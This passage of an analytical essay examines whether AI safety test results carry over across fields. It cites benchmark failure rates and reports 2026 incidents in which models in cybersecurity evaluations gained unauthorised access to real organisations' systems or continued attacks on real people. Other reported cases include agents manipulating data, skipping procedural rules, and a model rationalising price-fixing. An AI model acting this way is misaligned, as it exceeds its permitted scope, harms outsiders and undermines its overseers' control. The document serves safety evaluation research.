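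The strong version is less well supported, especially for Opus 4.8, the most careful model, which skipped the evidence only 3.7% of the time overall. If its rates differed by at least 10 points between fields, it must have skipped the evidence at least 10% of the time in its weakest field, nearly three times its average. A difference that is small relative to o3's failure rate can therefore be large relative to Opus 4.8's.

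Three of the four models looked most often in healthcare. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that safety training makes models more careful in fields that seem high-stakes, such as medicine and finance, although its summary of which fields were less safe appears to contradict this. If the suggestion is right, tests in software could underestimate a model's caution in medicine and overestimate it in fields that seem mundane, such as housing.

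The design probably makes safety results seem to carry over to other fields better than they do. Every scenario is about launching software, with the same points at stake and the same descriptions of possible faults, so a model needs no medical knowledge to see the risk in the healthcare version. Each field also has only one role and one background memo, so the memo's wording could account for some of the differences between fields. Wording mattered in borderline cases. When Tafveez replaced vague background records with a report that might exist, between 48% and 80% of selected decisions changed, even though the new wording gave no more information about the risk.

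How often a model looked for evidence was also partly separate from how often it acted on what it found. Opus 4.8 looked most often but stopped the launch in only 53.0% of the cases it inspected, compared with 74.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Much of this gap is probably because Opus 4.8 also inspected trivial cases, in which going ahead was the right choice. It stopped every launch that should have been stopped under the study's rules, while o3 stopped 88.0% of those it inspected. A single score for "caution" would hide these differences even within one field.

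### Larger differences in other studies

Other comparisons found much wider gaps. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, complied with 44% of test requests on average, but the rate was 8% for trafficking and 93% for surveillance. (The paper elsewhere gives 71 points as the largest gap between categories, which doesn't match these figures and may be an average over several models.) These are kinds of harm rather than professional fields, but a developer that tested only one of them would badly misjudge the other.

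*ToolAlignBench* (2026) gave models tools and put them in situations where their instructions conflicted with other values. The misalignment rate ranged from 24.4% in scenarios about labour rights to 42.5% in environmental ones. The paper suggests that models override instructions more often where safety training has emphasised the harm involved, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave less weight to harm. The 18-point spread is still evidence that a model handles similar conflicts differently depending on the subject.

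Some of the largest differences occur within a single field. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models had to check whether experimental data met certain statistical thresholds and then write a report. They misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in 4.5% when it was for renewing a government research grant. Both tasks belong to academic research and require almost the same steps. This is only one pair of scenarios, but such a large difference makes it hard to treat any field as having a single failure rate.

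Safety results also vary within software. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) measured how often AI agents followed rules under time pressure and pressure from authority. They followed them roughly 35% to 60% of the time in code security, but often less than 20% to 30% of the time in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. The paper's explanation is that code security rules tend to be simple checks, while DevOps and privacy rules require steps in a fixed order, which agents skip to finish the task. If so, a privacy test may predict behaviour in DevOps better than a code security test does. Legal and medical work also depends heavily on procedure, so tests of procedural software tasks might be useful there.

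Honesty may carry over better than concern for other people. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) tested whether three kinds of intervention could reverse a model's usual recommendation. None reversed the recommendations of the commercial GPT and Claude models in scenarios about honesty or physical safety. In scenarios about the welfare of third parties, the interventions reversed GPT's recommendation 78% of the time and Claude's 11%. The paper suggests that models are firmest where their developers see the highest risk. However, only four scenarios concerned physical safety, and the 78% and 11% appear to be seven and one out of nine, so these results are weak evidence by themselves.

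### What an average can hide

Uneven failure rates matter more when a test suite has a different mix of fields from real use. Suppose that a model fails 1% of software tasks and 10% of everything else. A suite that is 90% software would report

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If software makes up only 30% of real use, the rate people experience is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

The reported figure is too low by a factor of almost four, even though each test is accurate. The 30% share is hypothetical, but it lies between software's share of agents' tool calls and programming's much smaller share of ChatGPT messages, which is 4.2%. With a 4.2% share, the failure rate in use would be 9.6%.

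The imbalance can also mislead a company about what to fix:

| Change to the model | Failure rate in the suite | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Halve failures in software | 1.45% | 7.15% |
| Halve failures elsewhere | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The two improvements look almost equally good in the suite, but the first barely helps users, while the second nearly halves the failures they encounter. A team that finds software faults easier to fix would naturally choose the first.

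A developer can correct much of this without writing new tests, by reporting each field separately and weighting the results by actual use. But the corrected figure is imprecise when the smaller fields have few test items. If the suite has 1,000 items, the 10% failure rate is based on 10 failures in 100 items, and the true failure rate in use could be from about 4% to more than 12%. If the strong version of the general-traits argument were true, the correction would be unnecessary, because failure rates would be about the same in every field and any mix of fields would give about the same average.

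### Failures in a field the testers knew well

During cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, models acted against real outside systems. The testers had not expected this, even though computer security is the field where their familiarity should help most.

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during an exercise. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they had acted recklessly.

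The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access, as was then standard in its tests of this kind.

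AISI had expected the models to use the internet to download tools, not to take action against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, partly because this hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. AISI therefore assumed, much as defenders of concentrated testing do, that good conduct learned elsewhere would carry over to a new situation.

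Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release "did not anticipate" its own incidents. It had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, a gap that had little to do with how well the testers understood computer security. The exercises were good at measuring whether a model could break into a system, but nobody had properly tested whether it would stop when every permitted route failed. Counting cybersecurity tests would therefore have overstated how much testers knew about how the models would behave.

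Staff experience may even have contributed to the problem. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early exercises that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now regards removing the exercises as a mistake. The test results were a weak warning, but a better one than staff impressions, whereas staff impressions had been the better guide to OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

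The incidents also led to an unusually good test of carry-over within software. Anthropic put eight models in a simulated security exercise and recorded how often they did something severely harmful. It also gave them other coding tasks, in software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, and DevOps, that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking the limits of the test environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

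| Model | Security exercise | Other coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

Mythos 5 did badly on both tests, which is consistent with a general tendency to misbehave. Across the whole group, though, the rank correlation between the two tests is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The tests also counted different kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI auditor that improvised the scenarios may have put more pressure on some models than on others. Even so, if security results can't reliably rank models on other coding tasks, they are unlikely to rank them reliably on legal advice.

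One earlier warning came from outside software, in a business test where Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing after previously describing the practice as unethical. Anthropic sees this as a milder form of the biased reasoning in the security incidents. If the two share a cause, that is a reason to test in many fields, because the first sign of a general fault may appear in any of them.

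In a follow-up, AISI found another way good conduct can fail to carry over. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation and added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Six of the seven models they compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked directly, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs even when a summary of its earlier work included an instruction not to attack.

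Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Most tests of legal and medical advice consist of direct questions, so they could miss this failure in an agent that files court documents or manages prescriptions. Long software tasks may be a better guide to how such agents behave than a legal quiz, though they would not test whether the documents were legally correct.

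Outside experts disagreed about how far the testers were at fault. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents, including others at OpenAI and Meta. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Both views are compatible with AISI's account that its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system about three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour.
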